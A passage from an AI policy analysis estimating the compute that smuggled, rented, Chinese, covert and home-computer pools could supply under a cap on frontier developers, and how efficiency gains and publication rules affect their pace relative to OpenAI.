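At *ρ* = 0, there are no ceilings. At −0.2, every pool except the volunteers' could in principle match OpenAI's current pace. At −0.4, only the smuggled, rented and Chinese chips could. If OpenAI uses three quarters of its research compute for experiments instead of half, all the ceilings fall by a third. That is quite possible, because Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

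No pool has nearly unlimited labor, so actual paces would be far below these ceilings. If a pool had equally good models and a proportional share of human researchers, its pace relative to OpenAI's would roughly match its share of the research compute. One developer with all the smuggled chips would therefore go at less than a third of OpenAI's pace. The allotments are also small compared with what OpenAI's heaviest users get. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers there use up to $23,000 of AI a day. At $2.50 per chip per hour, that would rent about 380 chips. If each researcher needed that many, half of China's chips would supply about 3,900 researchers instead of 38,000.

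A cap changes the comparison by limiting how much of its compute a company can use for capabilities research. If OpenAI could use only 15% of its 6 million H100e for that research, it would have 900,000, the same as the estimate for smuggled chips. Under a 5% limit, it would have 300,000. The covert project would then have 1.7 times as much research compute as OpenAI, and the paid graphics cards would nominally come close to OpenAI's total.

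### Which chips one project could use

The capacities in the first table, with the paid cards for home computers, add up to about 5.8 million H100e, but this counts 1.4 million twice. China's total already includes the 900,000 smuggled chips, and a covert Chinese project would take its 500,000 from the same stock. Stolen weights add no chips to the total.

To avoid double counting, an analyst can start with the Chinese figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which excludes smuggled and rented chips, and add both. Epoch AI's estimate from customs records is less suitable because some smuggled servers passed through Chinese customs and may already be in it. Megaspeed's missing chips, up to 111,000 H100e, could still be counted twice, as both smuggled and rented.

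On this basis, Chinese organizations could use about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025: 1.2 million that they had made or legally bought, 660,000 smuggled and 1.03 million rented. This was 1.7 times what OpenAI had for all purposes, and nearly half of the 6.1 million that the five largest American developers had between them. By the end of 2026 the Chinese total had grown to perhaps 4.0 million, assuming that rentals stayed level, but OpenAI's had probably grown to about 6 million, which would put the Chinese total at about two-thirds of OpenAI's.

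A government that merged its developers could use many of these chips for one program, as in *AI 2027*, but not all of them. ChinaTalk estimates that serving China's AI users takes 431,000 H100e, and the rest are of different types and spread across many buildings. Suppose the state could use half the chips on its own soil, or 1.5 million. It would then have half as much research compute as OpenAI and, using its own models, weaker automated researchers. If it stole OpenAI's best model, its automated researchers would be as good as OpenAI's, and its only remaining disadvantage would be a shortage of chips. If OpenAI were also under a 15% cap, the state would have 1.7 times as much research compute as OpenAI.

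Rented chips would add as many as another million H100e, at least until the coalition cut them off. A careful state would use them for automated researchers and run its experiments on chips at home. If it then lost the rentals, it would have fewer automated researchers, which it could partly make up for with better software, and its experiments would continue.

Home computers are poorly suited to such a project. The paid network would add 275,000 H100e to the state's 1.5 million, but only for work that small models can do. The network of small clusters is more useful to a state because each cluster can run a strong open or stolen model, and its chips would work just as well in a data center if the state stopped hiding them.

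### Price, inference efficiency and training efficiency

All these comparisons assume that software stays the same. But the computing needed for a given capability falls every year, so a fixed pool of chips can do more over time.

The largest measured changes are in prices. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in a program at MIRI, calculated the cost of running the tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by multiplying a model's price per output token by the number of tokens it produces during the tests. For each of several scores, Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model that had reached that score by each date. The cost fell by a median factor of 73 a year, so a test run that cost $1,000 would cost about $14 a year later.

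The estimated decline in cost varies greatly with the method. Giving more weight to the more precise trends produced a decline of 32,000-fold a year, because one trend began with o1, OpenAI's expensive first reasoning model. Without that trend, the weighted figure was 27-fold. Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the capability, with a median of 50-fold. All these figures measure how quickly an existing capability gets cheaper, and are weak evidence of what it costs to reach a new one.

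They also do not show how many fewer chips a task needs. A price reflects the seller's profit, improvements in hardware and the cost of renting chips, which rose by about 30% in 2026 as demand outgrew supply. Epoch AI estimates that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The world's capacity to run agents also grew 4.6-fold in a year while its rated computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the average H100e became about 1.8 times as good at this work. Together, these two hardware improvements would account for a price decline of about 2.3-fold. The remaining 32-fold or so would come from software, smaller models and changes in profit margins. This division is rough, but the owner of an old smuggled chip gets none of the improvement in hardware.

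Inference efficiency is the amount of useful work a given chip can do with a finished model. Much of the improvement comes from smaller models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla rule gives the model size that makes the best use of a given amount of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that models were shrinking relative to this size by about 42% a year, because developers were training smaller models on more data. Such a model takes less compute to run but more to train than a Chinchilla-sized one of the same quality. A network that cannot do this extra training has to wait for a developer to release such a model.

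Training efficiency is how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. Developers can, to some extent, make up for less training compute with more inference. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did as well on some tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times more inference to compensate, although the token counts given as an example differ by a factor of only 14. At either ratio, a project that cannot train a large model could make up part of the difference by using more inference on a smaller one.

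Letting a small model think for longer helps least on the tasks where an evader most needs it. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla studied, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens. The gains also depend on the model and the task. OpenAI has released two open-weight models, one trained with about nine times the compute of the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per additional token, while the smaller one gained more on a test of customer service. AI research probably resembles scientific programming more than customer service, so someone doing it with small models on gaming cards would probably gain less from extra thinking than someone with larger models.

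### What a fixed pool can do later

Running automated researchers depends on inference efficiency, while experiments and new models depend mainly on training efficiency. The combined rate for AI research is therefore hard to estimate, but it should be well below 73-fold a year. Suppose the number of chips needed for the same research falls by two-thirds each year. Without buying any more chips, a network of small clusters with 100,000 H100e could then do after one year what 300,000 H100e could do at the start, and after two years what 900,000 could. By then it would have caught up with what all the smuggled chips in China can do today.

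More generally, if a task needs *N* chips today and a project has *P*, and needs fall by a factor of *g* each year, the project can do the task after

*t* = ln(*N* ÷ *P*) ÷ ln *g* years.

The table shows how long each pool would need to match the research OpenAI can do today with 3 million H100e. Rahman assumes the slower rate of software progress under MIRI's treaty.

| Pool | Needs fall 3-fold a year | Needs fall 1.5-fold a year |
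|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | 1.0 years | 2.6 years |
| Smuggled chips | 1.1 years | 3.0 years |
| Covert project | 1.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Paid graphics cards | 2.2 years | 5.9 years |
| Small clusters | 3.1 years | 8.4 years |
| Volunteers' graphics cards | 6.0 years | 16 years |

For the graphics cards, these times are too short, because a card's memory does not grow and some experiments will never fit. The table also measures every pool against a fixed point, and OpenAI will have advanced by the time a pool reaches it. In 2023 OpenAI's fleet was about 103,000 H100e, roughly the size of the network of small clusters. With today's methods, such a network could do far more than OpenAI could then, but OpenAI's fleet has since grown more than fiftyfold. A regulator who fears that an evader will overtake the leader should compare pools with the leader's current compute. The fixed comparison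 is right for a regulator who fears that anyone at all will reach some dangerous capability, and by that measure small pools become more worrying every year.

Fixed thresholds weaken at the same rate. If software efficiency triples each year, MIRI's registration threshold of 16 H100e would have to fall to 1.8 H100e, less than a single B200, after two years to cover the same research. After a little over three years, one RTX 5090 could do what 16 H100s could at the start, as far as its memory allowed. A training limit of 10^24 FLOP would permit a model as good as one that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier. Regulators can lower the thresholds, but they would eventually have to register gaming computers.

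The amount of computing a researcher uses can also grow, and lately it has grown faster than efficiency. The median OpenAI researcher used about four times as much AI in October as in mid-August. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the computing needed for the same work would have fallen by only about a sixth over those two months. Forty H100e may therefore be far too little for a competitive researcher in 2028, even if it is more than enough to do what a researcher's agents do today.

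### Whether the gains would continue under a cap

Many of these gains come from the companies that a cap would slow. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI spends about ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. One likely reason is that a leader has to run many experiments to find out which ideas work. Followers can skip much of that experimentation by copying what succeeded, but a cap would leave them less to copy.

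Suppose capped developers produce 70% of the yearly improvement and a cap cuts their contribution to a fifth of its normal level. Total progress would fall to 44% of its normal rate, and the threefold yearly gain would become 3^0.44, or about 1.6-fold. After two years, the network with 100,000 H100e could do what 260,000 could at the start, instead of 900,000. The 70% and one-fifth figures are guesses, and the result assumes that developers outside the cap do not speed up their own research. But it suggests that a cap on the leaders would also slow outsiders, including those the regulator never finds.

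Progress in inference efficiency would probably slow less than progress in training efficiency, because human engineers could keep improving inference even under a full pause. A company that had to devote 70% of its computing to customers would have a strong incentive to pay engineers for this work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes demand for tokens as growing much faster than supply, so each improvement would let the company sell more. The cap would thus encourage progress that also lets evaders run more AI researchers on the same chips.

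Whether evaders benefit from software progress depends partly on what companies publish. A company can keep a faster way of running a model secret if it uses the method only on its own servers. But if it releases an efficient open-weight model, anyone who downloads it gets much of the benefit without knowing how it was made. Secrecy therefore helps a cap only if it covers both weights and methods and companies can protect them from theft, which is harder for methods than for weights.

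Under the AI Futures Project's 70/25/5 proposal, companies would instead publish their safety work. The group assumes this work would advance capabilities as much as the companies' own 5% does, so about half of each company's progress could be available to everyone, including a covert project. The group would start with a safety share of 5% rather than 25%, which should reveal about a fifth as much, and would let companies withhold code that reveals a model's architecture.

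Others want more openness. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes disclosing scientific findings about AI as a return to earlier practice. OpenAI published the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed findings on how computing and data affect capabilities in 2022. Disclosure would help outside experts follow AI progress and work on safety. Under a cap, it would also give better methods to people with uncapped chips.

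A government could ask companies for capability measurements and computing totals while letting them keep their training methods secret. Outsiders could then follow progress without learning how to reproduce it. But under the 70/25/5 proposal, auditors who couldn't see those methods would need another way to keep capabilities work out of the safety share.
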